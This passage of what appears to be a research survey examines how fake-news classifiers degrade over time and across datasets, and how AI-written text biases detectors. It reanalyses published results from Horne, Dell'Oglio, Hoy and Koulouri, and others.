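Horne and his co-authors took 48 outlets that cover American politics from NELA-GT-2018, their own news collection. Sixteen were mainstream, such as Reuters and NPR, 16 were unreliable, such as Infowars, and 16 were biased, such as Daily Kos and RedState. Each article took its outlet's label, based on ratings from NewsGuard and a second expert list, OpenSources. The outlets published about 158,500 articles between 1 February and 6 November 2018. The researchers deliberately chose outlets at the extremes, which makes the task easier than sorting everything in a news feed.

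Their classifiers used 99 measurements of the article's text, 97 of its title, and whether the outlet had a Wikipedia page. The measurements included parts of speech, punctuation, words in capitals, reading difficulty, emotional language, and the number of dates and places, but not particular words such as "Trump" or "Washington". They trained two random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote, on articles from the first two weeks of February. One separated mainstream articles from unreliable ones, and the other separated them from biased ones. Both then classified the articles from each later week without further training.

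| Test | Mainstream or unreliable (ROC-AUC) | Mainstream or biased (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Same two weeks, familiar outlets | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 38 weeks later, familiar outlets | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Start of the test, unfamiliar outlets | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Horne and colleagues call this decline slow, and slower than they expected. Verhoeven and colleagues are gloomier about the field, arguing that misinformation changes much faster than moderators can label it. The same figures can support either description. At 0.94, the forest ranks a random unreliable article and a random mainstream one in the wrong order 6 times in 100. At 0.87 it does so 13 times in 100, so its ranking errors roughly doubled in nine months. But the forest was still far better than chance, and its decline was much smaller than the collapse on Twitter15.

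The starting score may also be slightly inflated. It comes from a random split of a single fortnight's articles, so the training and test sets cover the same stories, and some of the later decline could come from losing that overlap. The decline steepened near the end of the period, but Horne and colleagues could not tell whether the midterm elections or ordinary drift caused this. They expect the decline to continue, though ten months of data from one year are too little to extrapolate from.

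Writing style can also become a less reliable clue over time, as the results for separate groups of measurements show. With the style group alone, mostly grammar and punctuation, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.74 on unreliable news, but only from 0.83 to 0.78 on biased news. Horne and colleagues suggest this is because the unreliable outlets often "break news", while the biased ones mostly write opinion pieces about it. The complexity of the titles and the biased words in them were weaker clues but changed less. The combination of groups kept working over time, presumably because some clues stayed useful when others drifted.

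The Wikipedia field was also among the most useful inputs. It describes the outlet and is the same for every article the outlet publishes, so some of the classifier's stability may come from information about the source.

For the last row of the table, they removed ten outlets at random from training, tested on those ten, and repeated this 50 times. Changing the outlets immediately lowered the score on unreliable news by 8 points, about as much as it fell over 38 weeks with familiar outlets. The average score on unfamiliar outlets then declined more slowly. Results varied widely, with a plotted range from about 0.40, worse than guessing, to 1.0. Some of this spread comes from lopsided draws, such as one mainstream outlet and nine unreliable ones, and from outlets that published few articles.

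### What retraining repairs

Horne and colleagues then retrained the forest every week, using either the last two, four or eight weeks of articles or all the articles so far. By the 38th week, retraining had raised ROC-AUC by up to 0.08 on unreliable news and 0.07 on biased news, which made up for roughly the whole loss. Training on the last eight weeks worked almost as well as training on everything. Replacing only the trees that had started to perform badly took less computation and came close to full retraining, but adapted slightly more slowly.

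They use a standard distinction to explain what such retraining has to correct. If *x* stands for an article's measurements and *y* for its label, the data at time *t* follow a joint distribution that splits into two parts:

*p*ₜ(*x*, *y*) = *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) *p*ₜ(*x*)

The first part, *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*), is the probability that an article with given measurements is fake. It changes when a clue starts to mean something else, for instance if unreliable outlets adopt the sober style of a newswire. Horne and colleagues call this real drift. The second part, *p*ₜ(*x*), is how common each kind of article is. It changes when the news moves from a court hearing to an election, even if every clue keeps its meaning. They call this virtual drift and expect it to be more common in news.

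Retraining can correct both, but only with fresh labels. Labeling by publisher provides these immediately for new articles from known outlets. The test therefore shows that a classifier can keep up with outlets whose reputation somebody has already judged, but not how quickly a developer could retrain a model that needs each story labeled separately.

### Later years and other publishers

Verhoeven and colleagues' benchmark, misinfo-general, covers a longer period and more kinds of change. Its 4.2 million articles date from 2017 to 2022 and carry the publisher-level labels described earlier. They use these labels to simulate covariate shift, a change in *p*(*x*). They test six axes of change: time, event, topic, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation.

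The three tests remove different clues. The time test keeps the same publishers, so a classifier can still recognise them. The publisher test uses publishers that are absent from the training data, but that data may still include similar sites. A test on an unseen type of misinformation removes those too. If the training data includes no conspiracy sites, for example, a classifier tested on one has trained on neither that site nor the sites most like it.

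In these tests, unseen kinds of publisher hurt performance more than a change of year did. This agrees with the smaller experiment on 48 outlets, and with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a classifier does best on new sites that resemble a training site with the same label. When a whole category is held out of training, few of its sites have such a match in the training data.

Classifiers also did worse on publishers with fewer articles, as one would expect when training minimises the average penalty over all articles. A site that supplies 100 of 100,000 training articles has 0.1 per cent of the weight in that average, so a classifier can get all 100 wrong with little effect on it. A site with 10,000 articles has a hundred times the weight. If the test set has the same proportions, errors on small sites also barely change the overall test score.

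### Why studies of time disagree

Differences in which clues survive from one period to the next can explain the apparently conflicting results. Suppose a classifier adds up points for "fake" and converts the total *s* into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*s*). An article from an unreliable site gets 2 points for its style and 2 for the names it mentions, giving a probability of 98 per cent. A year later the site writes in the same style about new people, so only the 2 style points remain. The probability is still 88 per cent, and the classifier flags the article. A model that took all 4 points from names would now give a probability of 50 per cent, equivalent to guessing. It could do worse than that if names it had learned to associate with fakes began to appear in accurate reports.

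ISOT resembles the first case, since it covers a short period in which Reuters and the flagged websites kept the same habits. Zhou and colleagues' study, which tested classifiers on each month of 2019 and found no clear decline, also resembles the first case. Twitter15 is closer to the second, because learning that tweets about Paul Walker are true doesn't help a model classify next year's rumours. The random forests of Horne and colleagues fall between the two. They could not use names, but the style of unreliable outlets drifted while those outlets covered different news.

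So no single rate of ageing applies to all fake-news classifiers. A developer who knows only that a model lost 2 points in a year can't tell whether it learned lasting features of false stories or learned to recognise outlets that happened not to change.

### When AI writes both kinds of news

Until recently, writing style mostly changed gradually. Language models made faster change possible, because a reliable newspaper and a publisher of fake news can now use the same program to write their articles.

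Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) foresaw the difficulty in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, before language models were in wide use. Stylometry, which identifies a text's author or character from its style, had worked on human misinformation because people write differently when they deceive. A language model writes in much the same style whatever its user's motive, so style may show that a machine wrote the text but not whether the text is true. To demonstrate this, they built two benchmarks, one for text completion and one for editing help, in which legitimate and malicious uses of a model produce similar writing.

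In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) measured how training on AI-written fake news affects a classifier. They had ChatGPT write new fake articles based on the existing fakes in PolitiFact and GossipCop, the two parts of FakeNewsNet. They then trained ten classifiers, two sizes each of five transformers, on a mixture in which people had written all the real articles and half the fake ones, and ChatGPT had written the other half of the fake ones.

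The classifiers caught 98 to 100 per cent of ChatGPT's fake articles but only 30 to 78 per cent of those written by people. The difference seems to be at least partly due to ChatGPT's style, because when Su and colleagues had it reword real articles, the classifiers accepted only 24 to 60 per cent of them as real. The table gives the share of each kind that four of the larger models classified correctly on the GossipCop data.

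| Model | Real, by people | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT | Real, reworded by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.9% | 78.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 52.6% |
| ALBERT | 93.0% | 56.4% | 98.5% | 58.0% |
| DeBERTa | 92.6% | 67.6% | 99.9% | 38.4% |

The rewording changed little that readers would notice. Two of the paper's authors compared 100 pairs of articles from each dataset and gave the reworded versions an average of 4.5 out of 5 for authenticity and the originals 4.6. Ratings by a paper's own authors are a modest check, but the meanings were also very close on a separate automatic measure.

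The training data explain most of the result. Every machine-written article in them was fake, so machine authorship was a perfect shortcut, much as "(Reuters)" is in ISOT, and a classifier could use it to get half the fakes right without learning anything about their content. The experiment shows how easily a dataset can create this bias. It does not prove that every detector has it, and Su and colleagues say that other data or models might give different results.

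They also looked for the shortcut in measurements similar to those of Horne and colleagues. On these measurements, ChatGPT's fakes differed more from genuine human articles than human fakes did. When they removed the measurements that most clearly separated the two kinds of fake, a logistic regression model caught more human fakes on GossipCop (53.9 per cent, up from 47.3), but it caught fewer machine-written ones (86.5, down from 95.8) and labelled fewer real articles as real. Removing a shortcut can lower the score on a dataset where the shortcut still works.

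This bias would make a classifier age even if false stories stayed exactly the same. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the genuine articles that people wrote and 76 per cent of those that ChatGPT had reworded. If *a* is the share of genuine news that passes through such a program, the overall false-alarm rate is

19(1 − *a*) + 76*a* per cent

With no AI rewording, the rate is 19 per cent. It rises to about 30 per cent when the program rewords a fifth of genuine articles and to about 48 per cent when it rewords half. These figures come from celebrity news and a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so they don't predict the rate for any current newsroom. But they illustrate how a change in the way journalists work could make a classifier fail even if its developer had tested it carefully on older articles.

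This is partly real drift, in the terms of the earlier formula. Machine-like prose predicts "fake" perfectly in the training data and much less well once reliable outlets use it. The real relationship between such prose and fake news may also have changed over time. Su and colleagues cite an estimate that production of machine-written articles grew by 79 per cent on mainstream sites and 342 per cent on misinformation sites between January 2022 and April 2023. A classifier trained during that period might have learned a clue that was somewhat useful then but became less reliable as more mainstream outlets adopted AI writing tools.

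Fresh training data helped here too. When Su and colleagues added reworded real articles to the training set, the classifiers correctly labelled 88 to 97 per cent of such articles in the test as real. Most also detected more of the human-written fakes, although one version of RoBERTa detected slightly fewer on PolitiFact. The added articles made the classifiers less likely to label real news as fake because of machine-like prose, but the classifiers still had no way to check an article's claims.

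### False details in mostly accurate stories

AI may also change what fake articles contain. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Ways to Be Fake* that most stories in older benchmarks are entirely false, whereas people working with AI often mix false details into accurate reports. Their benchmark has 6,798 machine-written fake articles on eight topics, based on claims that the fact-checking site Snopes investigated.

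They tested prompted language models, which need no training on the benchmark and so do not age in quite the same way as a fine-tuned classifier. The table shows the share of fakes that five of the configurations caught in one half of the collection. Results for the other half followed a similar pattern.

| Model | Invented story | Built on a false claim | Facts slightly altered | True claim, wrong context | True claim, invented context |
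|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 29.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 73.5% | 86.7% | 48.5% | 50.1% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 67.4% | 87.6% | 51.7% | 47.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 82.0% | 91.7% | 55.2% | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning | 91.5% | 94.7% | 66.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

The newer models are far better than GPT-4o, released in 2024, and the best one catches more than nine in ten wholly invented stories. It still misses about a third of stories with small alterations. Wang and colleagues conclude that detection of obvious fabrications has little room left to improve and that mixed stories are now the main difficulty.

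They also report that reasoning helps mainly with obvious fabrications, but their figures don't consistently show this. For Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning added about 11 points on slightly altered facts and 10 on invented stories. For GPT-5.1, it lowered the rate in three of the five columns.

All these percentages are recall, because every article in the benchmark is fake. A program that labelled everything fake would score 100 per cent. GPT-4o's very low scores may mean that it labels well-written articles real unless something is plainly wrong, and some of the newer models' advantage could come from labelling articles fake more readily. Measuring their false alarms would require a matching set of genuine articles.

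The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because they depend on how the researchers produced each article, and a few articles could not be confirmed as true or false. In a sample taken after cleaning, 96 per cent of articles passed the researchers' quality check.

Even so, the differences between columns suggest that a test score can also go out of date when the mix of fakes changes. If four-fifths of the fakes in a stream were invented stories and the rest had slightly altered facts, Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning would catch 86 per cent of them at the rates in the table. If the proportions were reversed, it would catch 71 per cent, even though neither the model nor its detection rate for each kind had changed. Wang and colleagues did not measure how common each kind is in circulation, so their results don't show how large the actual shift is.

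GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both did better on stories about AI and technology than on those about COVID-19 and public health. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contain more about technology, and that the models may lack the specialist or regional knowledge needed for stories about public health and local affairs.

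## Ten datasets: training on one and testing on the others

Most of the tests so far changed one feature of the data, whereas a cross-dataset test changes nearly everything at once. In 2019, Janicka, Pszona and Wawer, in *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, trained classifiers on each of four collections and tested them on the other three:

- Kaggle, 20,800 articles from a competition on that site, with labels based on a list of unreliable websites.
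- LIAR, without its three middle grades, so that only "true" statements face "false" and "pants on fire" ones.
- AMT, 240 true stories and a fake version of each, written by paid crowd workers.
- Buzzfeed, 91 fake stories that did well on Facebook and 91 real ones.

The classifiers used 279 measurements of grammar, readability and vocabulary type, which Janicka and colleagues expected to depend less on topic than individual words do. The table gives accuracy for XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

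| Trained on | Kaggle | LIAR | AMT | Buzzfeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 97.7% | 62.8% | 48.3% | 35.2% |
| LIAR | 48.6% | 65.3% | 49.6% | 51.1% |
| AMT | 42.0% | 46.3% | 76.7% | 58.8% |
| Buzzfeed | 55.4% | 58.6% | 56.7% | 78.3% |

Janicka and colleagues report a 20 per cent fall in accuracy. Averaged over their four algorithms, accuracy was 75 per cent on the dataset used for training and 53 per cent on the others. Even the 62.8 per cent on LIAR is slightly worse than labelling every statement fake, which would be correct for 63.4 per cent of the statements they kept.

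In the Kaggle collection, the fake articles were harder to read and had fewer past-tense verbs than the true ones. Neither difference appeared in the other three collections, so the clues that made Kaggle easy to classify did not help with the others.

### Four collections about one election

These collections differ in topic and length, which might explain the whole fall in performance. Hoy and Koulouri, in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (2022), therefore chose four collections of full articles about American politics from around the 2016 election, and avoided satire and clickbait. They combined six algorithms with five kinds of input, from word counts to BERT, and averaged the results.

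| Trained on | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 95% | 52% |
| Kaggle "Fake or Real" | 86% | 52% |
| Kaggle competition | 90% | 36% |
| FakeNewsNet (422 articles) | 54% | 54% |

Their abstract reports drops of around 50 per cent, but *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (Hoy and Koulouri, 2025) gives about 30 per cent for the same study. The falls in the table are 43, 34, 54 and 0 points, so the abstract's figure is close to the largest fall and Hoy and Koulouri's is close to the average.

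The 36 per cent is odd because the datasets have roughly equal numbers of fake and real articles, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. A classifier can only do much worse than that if it has learned something useful and applies it backwards. The most likely explanation is that the competition dataset's labels were reversed. Hoy and Koulouri state that 0 means fake in that dataset, but in the data key reproduced in the GitHub project *fake news*, 0 means reliable and 1 means unreliable. Hoy and Koulouri's counts of true and fake articles are also the reverse of those in Janicka and colleagues' paper. The words that pushed their model towards "fake" on this dataset included "Mr" and "Ms", which are typical of *The New York Times*.

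Hoy's doctoral thesis, *An Investigation into the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (2024), gives results for each pair of datasets, using a slightly different set of algorithms. All six pairs that involve the competition dataset score below 50 per cent, and the other six score between 53 and 65. Hoy takes the low scores as a sign that the articles differ fundamentally. But if the competition dataset's labels were reversed relative to the others, an accuracy of *x* on any of its six pairs should be 1 − *x*. The twelve pairs would then range from 53 to 70 per cent and average about 60. For the three larger datasets, the average fall from the home scores in the table would be about 30 points.

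So some of what the classifiers learned probably did transfer, but not much, even with topic and period held roughly constant. The reversal would also undermine Hoy and Koulouri's finding that measures of style held up better than words, particularly on the competition dataset. With reversed labels, a score closer to 50 per cent there would mean that less had transferred.

### Ten datasets in four designs

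*An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tests twelve methods on ten English datasets, with only the text as input and two possible labels. Nine of the methods are word-count models, neural networks, the fine-tuned transformers BERT and DeBERTa, and MERMAID, which sends each text to specialised sub-networks and is meant for unfamiliar domains. The other three are prompted language models, whose scores changed little from one design to another.

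There were four designs:

- Same dataset: train on one part of a dataset and test on another.
- Cross-dataset: train on one whole dataset and test on each of the other nine, which gives 90 scores for each trained method.
- Mixed training: train on 100 fake and 100 real items from every dataset, 2,000 in all, and test on the remainder of each.
- Leave one dataset out: train on nine datasets together and test on the tenth.

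These are the median F1 scores for some of the trained methods.

| Method | Same dataset | Cross-dataset | Mixed training | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | 0.695 | 0.515 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Logistic regression (word counts) | 0.765 | 0.520 | 0.71 | Unclear |
| BERT | 0.805 | 0.510 | 0.77 | Unclear |
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| MERMAID | Not run | Not run | 0.67 | 0.645 |

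Two cells are unclear because BERT and logistic regression have the same ten scores in the detailed leave-one-out results. The support vector machine and one neural network also match each other on all ten, and a second network differs from them on one. Somebody probably copied rows by mistake, and the paper does not show which rows are genuine.

DeBERTa did best when tested on the same dataset it was trained on, scoring 17 points higher than Naive Bayes. When tested on other datasets, its lead shrank to 2 points, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the trained methods.

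The next table gives DeBERTa's results for each dataset. The figures for training on one dataset and testing on the other nine combine the published averages for general and narrow topics.

| Dataset | Items | Trained and tested here | Trained here, tested on the other nine | Trained on the other nine, tested here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT (news articles) | 44,271 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Infodemic (COVID-19 posts) | 10,557 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
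| Cidii (Islamic issues) | 722 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Horne (political articles) | 326 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 554 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| PolitiFact (political articles) | 504 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Celebrity (gossip articles) | 500 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| FakeVsSatire (political articles) | 486 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| LIAR-PLUS (short statements) | 12,784 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
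| Fakes (war in Syria) | 804 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

DeBERTa generalized worst from the three datasets on which it scored highest when trained and tested on the same dataset. After training on ISOT, it scored perfectly on ISOT but averaged 0.47 on the other datasets. After training on 554 items about the Notre-Dame fire, it averaged 0.63 on the others, even though ISOT has about 80 times as many items. Ten datasets are too few to establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if near-perfect scores within a dataset come from strong shortcuts.

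Training on a mix of the datasets nearly restored the scores that models got when trained and tested on the same dataset. With only 200 ISOT articles among its 2,000 training items, DeBERTa scored 0.98 on the rest of ISOT. This is encouraging for developers who can label a few hundred examples of the material their classifier will handle. But a model trained this way may learn each dataset's shortcuts separately rather than how to recognise falsehood in general. Testing on a dataset left out of the mix is a better check of that general ability.

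### General topics, narrow topics, articles and posts

Dell'Oglio and colleagues also asked whether the kind of dataset matters. They called six datasets generic, because they cover broad subjects such as politics or celebrities, and four narrow, because they concern one event or issue. In a second analysis, they separated the six datasets made up only of articles from the four that contain posts, short claims or a mixture of lengths. The scores below are DeBERTa's published scores, averaged over the training datasets in each group.

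| Trained on | Tested on generic datasets | Tested on narrow datasets |
|---|---|---|
| A generic dataset | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| A narrow dataset | 0.53 | 0.52 |

| Trained on | Tested on articles | Tested on posts, claims and mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Posts, claims or mixtures | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Training on a generic dataset improved results on other generic datasets by about 6 points. Training on a narrow dataset did not help with other narrow ones, which is unsurprising because they cover events as different as a fire in Paris and a war in Syria. Models did slightly better on articles, whichever group they had trained on.

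Dell'Oglio and colleagues interpret these results differently, concluding that matching the genre consistently gives better scores, that a mismatch is a substantial cause of failure, and that training on articles transfers to short texts better than the reverse. But some of their examples treat the dataset at the head of a column as the test set, while the captions define it as the training set. If the captions are right, DeBERTa did slightly better when trained on short texts and tested on articles (0.55) than the reverse (0.53), and logistic regression did no better when the genres matched.

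All these differences are small compared with the drop of about 33 points between DeBERTa's median score on the dataset it was trained on and its median score on the others. A developer who picks training data of the right length and breadth should still expect most of that drop.

### Training on nine datasets

Training on nine datasets and testing on the tenth is closer to how a developer would work, since a developer with ten labelled datasets would use more than one. This raised DeBERTa's median score from 0.535 to 0.60, still far below its score when trained and tested on the same dataset. MERMAID beat DeBERTa on eight of the ten datasets, with its largest leads on the Notre-Dame fire (0.66 against 0.47) and PolitiFact (0.81 against 0.67). DeBERTa did better on Infodemic and ISOT.

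MERMAID needs a lot of data to do this. In the mixed design, with 2,000 training items, its median score was 0.67, lower than even logistic regression's, and it scored 0.25 on Cidii. Dell'Oglio and colleagues found that MERMAID was sending most texts to the same sub-network.

Both models scored highest on Horne, ISOT and PolitiFact. All three consist largely of political news, so when one was left out, the models still trained on political news from the other two. That made the test easier than one on a new subject. Neither model exceeded 0.47 on Cidii, which contains posts and articles about Islamic issues.

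The training data was also less varied than one might expect from nine datasets. Dell'Oglio and colleagues used every available item so that the mixture would resemble a company's archive. ISOT supplies 62 per cent of the items in the ten datasets, and ISOT, Infodemic and LIAR-PLUS together make up 95 per cent. Like small publishers in misinfo-general, the other datasets probably had little influence on training, so a balanced mixture might have given different results.

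### Why boosted trees seemed to hold up

An earlier comparison, *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (Iceland, 2023), came to a different conclusion about which models transfer best. It tested six transformers and six simpler models on headlines and short statements from five datasets: ISOT, LIAR, the Kaggle competition, FakeNewsNet and a COVID-19 collection. The transformers outperformed the simpler models on data from the dataset they were trained on, with up to 99.9 per cent accuracy on ISOT, but mostly scored an F1 of around 50 per cent on other datasets. Scores fell least for two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and the simpler AdaBoost. AdaBoost models trained on ISOT, LIAR or Kaggle all scored at least 74.8 on FakeNewsNet and the COVID-19 data.

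That is weak evidence of successful transfer, because a program that labeled every item true would get an F1 of 86 on FakeNewsNet and 80 on the COVID-19 data. Iceland treats true news as the positive class, and most of the items in those two datasets are true.

AdaBoost seems to have done something close to this. Each of its models consists of 50 tiny trees, and each tree tests the weight of a single word, such as "video" or "hillary". All headlines that contain none of a model's words get the same label. Iceland found that between 12 and 26 per cent of headlines, depending on the pair of datasets, contained at least one of the words. Each model therefore gave at least 74 per cent of the headlines the same default label, evidently "true".

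Iceland concludes instead that the words are good signs of fake news across datasets. Some may be, but an F1 below what a constant answer would score can't establish that. The case for boosted trees is weak. AdaBoost also did badly on new fake headlines that Iceland generated with a language model, detecting 47 per cent of those based on ISOT and 17 per cent of those based on the COVID-19 data. In Janicka and colleagues' experiments, which measured accuracy on mostly balanced data, XGBoost transferred worse than a linear model in eight of twelve pairs.

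### Whether the datasets disagree about "fake"

A serious objection to all these experiments is that two datasets may define "fake" differently. A classifier that has learned the first definition perfectly will then get items in the second dataset wrong, and the fall in its score will partly reflect disagreement between the people who made the labels. FakeVsSatire, for example, has no ordinary news. Its "real" class consists of satire, which another compiler might call fake. Dell'Oglio and colleagues accept that label differences explain some of their results and that their design cannot separate this cause from the others.

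A rough calculation indicates how much disagreement would be needed. Suppose a classifier matches the first dataset's definition with accuracy *a*, and the two definitions conflict on a share *d* of the items in the second dataset. If its mistakes are unrelated to the conflicts, its accuracy on the second dataset is

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The first term covers items on which the definitions agree and the classifier is right. The second covers items on which the definitions conflict and the classifier's mistake matches the other label. Hoy and Koulouri's ISOT models fell from 95 per cent accuracy to about 56 per cent, once the apparent label reversal is corrected. For disagreement alone to cause this drop, the definitions would have to conflict on 43 per cent of items (*d* = 0.43).

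Ordinary differences in definition are unlikely to change the labels of 43 per cent of political articles. Even moving LIAR's dividing line by one grade, a substantial change, would relabel at most about a fifth of its statements. Reversed labels are the extreme case (*d* = 1) and show how badly a labelling mistake can distort a cross-dataset score.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues checked the effect of satire by repeating the leave-one-out experiment without the datasets that contain it. The scores fluctuated, but the general pattern stayed the same. Excluding these datasets removes the clearest conflict, in FakeVsSatire and Horne, but does not address half-truths or publisher-level labels.

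They also suggest that models trained on the other datasets did poorly on LIAR-PLUS because its labels come from a six-grade scale. But they describe PolitiFact's labels the same way, and MERMAID scored 0.81 on that dataset. LIAR's short statements are hard to classify even for models trained on them, which explains the low score at least as well. Janicka and colleagues removed LIAR's middle grades, leaving only clear verdicts, and still none of their models trained on other datasets did better than always answering "fake".

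In the matched-topic study, Hoy and Koulouri chose articles about the same election, so a change of subject is unlikely to have caused most of the fall in performance. They also excluded satire, which removed one source of conflict between the datasets. But they did not hold the labelling method constant. ISOT labels articles by publisher, FakeNewsNet uses fact-checkers' verdicts, and the two Kaggle datasets come with little information about the source of their labels.

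A fairer test of the objection would use two collections with the same labelling rules. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) ran such a test in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, a student workshop paper. They trained BERT on articles from NELA-GT-2019 and tested it on other articles from that release and on NELA-GT-2020, which labels publishers the same way. The scores are F1 averaged over both classes.

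| Trained on | FakeNewsNet | ISOT | NELA-GT-2019 | NELA-GT-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsNet | 0.768 | 0.482 | Not run | Not run |
| ISOT | 0.224 | 0.999 | Not run | Not run |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.600 | 0.961 | 0.787 | 0.613 |

The score fell by 17 points from one release to the next, though the labelling policy had not changed. The later release covers another year and 519 sources instead of 261, so both time and unfamiliar publishers could be responsible. The share of fakes also rose from 22 to 52 per cent, but this probably had a small effect. A classifier that caught 60 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of real articles would score 0.80 with the first mix and 0.76 with the second. Zhou and colleagues' earlier test on unfamiliar sites also kept the labels consistent, and RoBERTa's score fell by 17 points there too.

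The ISOT model's 0.224 on FakeNewsNet is also too low to be explained mainly by differences in definition. Its accuracy there was 28.5 per cent, and about a quarter of the articles are fake, so the model must have called nearly everything fake. Verma's DistilBERT did much the same with Reuters stories on new topics. FakeNewsNet's celebrity gossip doesn't read like a Reuters report, and the ISOT model had probably learned to label anything unlike Reuters as fake.

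Kishi and colleagues also used the Kaggle competition data, but their test scores on it are doubtful. BERT reached only 0.631 after training on the same dataset, while other studies report accuracies of about 95 per cent. Kishi and colleagues attribute the low score to the official test split being stricter than a random one. According to *fake news*, however, the official test file has no labels, and they do not explain where their test labels came from.

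Adding NELA-GT-2019, with its publisher labels, to the training data raised scores on unfamiliar datasets by an average of 27 points and lowered scores on familiar ones by less than 1. The smaller datasets contributed little to the gain. When tested on FakeNewsNet and ISOT, a model trained on NELA-GT-2019 alone did better than one also trained on a different small dataset. When the researchers used the NELA articles without their labels, the benefit mostly disappeared, and the Kaggle-trained model's score on ISOT fell from 0.816 to 0.616.

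Breadth therefore seems to help even when the labels are crude. But the model trained on NELA-GT-2019 scored 0.961 on ISOT and only 0.600 on FakeNewsNet, which may reflect how the labels are defined. ISOT, like NELA-GT-2019, labels articles by publisher, while FakeNewsNet mostly has verdicts on individual stories. The difference could equally come from subject matter, since FakeNewsNet is mainly about celebrities, or from outlets shared by NELA-GT-2019 and ISOT. Reuters wrote every real article in ISOT and was among the sources in the 2018 NELA release. If it was still included in 2019, the model had already learned to classify Reuters articles as real.

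## Language models and web search: answers the model may already have seen

In the ten-dataset comparison, trained classifiers scored far lower on unfamiliar datasets, while prompted language models scored about the same across datasets. Nobody had fitted the language models to a particular fake-news dataset, so they could not rely on one dataset's quirks. But their general training text may include fact-checks of the claims in the test, or later reporting on how the stories turned out, so they may score well only because they have already seen the answers.

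### Prompts instead of training

Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Zephyr-7B, which are small by current standards, with about 7 to 32 billion adjustable weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the item to classify, while a few-shot prompt adds some labelled examples. The table compares these models with the two trained classifiers that scored best when one dataset was held out for testing. The few-shot examples came from the other nine datasets. The scores are F1, and the medians cover all ten datasets.

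| Method | Median | Cidii (Islamic issues) | NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | ISOT | FakeVsSatire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| MERMAID, trained | 0.645 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Llama, zero-shot | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Llama, few-shot | 0.715 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, zero-shot | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Qwen, few-shot | 0.775 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
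| Zephyr, zero-shot | 0.615 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Zephyr, few-shot | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Qwen had no training on fake news, yet its median was 17 points above DeBERTa's. The trained classifiers still did better on FakeVsSatire, where the "real" class consists of satire and general knowledge would not lead a model to call an invented story real. DeBERTa is also still the better choice for a developer who has labelled data of the right kind, since its scores are much higher when it is trained and tested on the same dataset.

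Examples helped most when they came from the test dataset itself. Llama's score on ISOT rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with ISOT examples, but fell from 0.74 to 0.63 with examples from the other nine datasets. Dell'Oglio and colleagues suggest that examples from elsewhere add noise, probably because examples show a model what the labels mean and which features go with them, and both differ between datasets. For instance, a satirical article labelled "real" could lead a model to treat made-up stories as real. Zephyr's median score still rose slightly with examples from other datasets.

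All ten datasets contain material from 2021 or earlier, which was public well before these models came out. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for whether the models had seen this material in training, so nobody can tell how much of Qwen's lead comes from memorization.

### Claims made after the training cutoff

One way to rule out memory is to test a model on claims from after its cutoff, the date its training text ends. Pelrine and colleagues did this in 2023 with LIAR-New, a set of statements that PolitiFact checked between October 2021 and November 2022. Most of GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, but it still made useful predictions on these statements. The researchers take this as a sign that it used general knowledge and not just labels it had seen.

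LIAR-New and the older LIAR do not give a clean before-and-after comparison, because about 85 per cent of LIAR-New's statements count as "fake", against about 44 per cent of LIAR's test statements. CT-FAN-22, a collection with four labels, gives better evidence that GPT-4 did not depend on one dataset. On its English part, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 67.8 per cent without further training. RoBERTa, trained on LIAR, had 47.5 per cent, and the best earlier system, trained on CT-FAN-22 itself, had 54.7 per cent.

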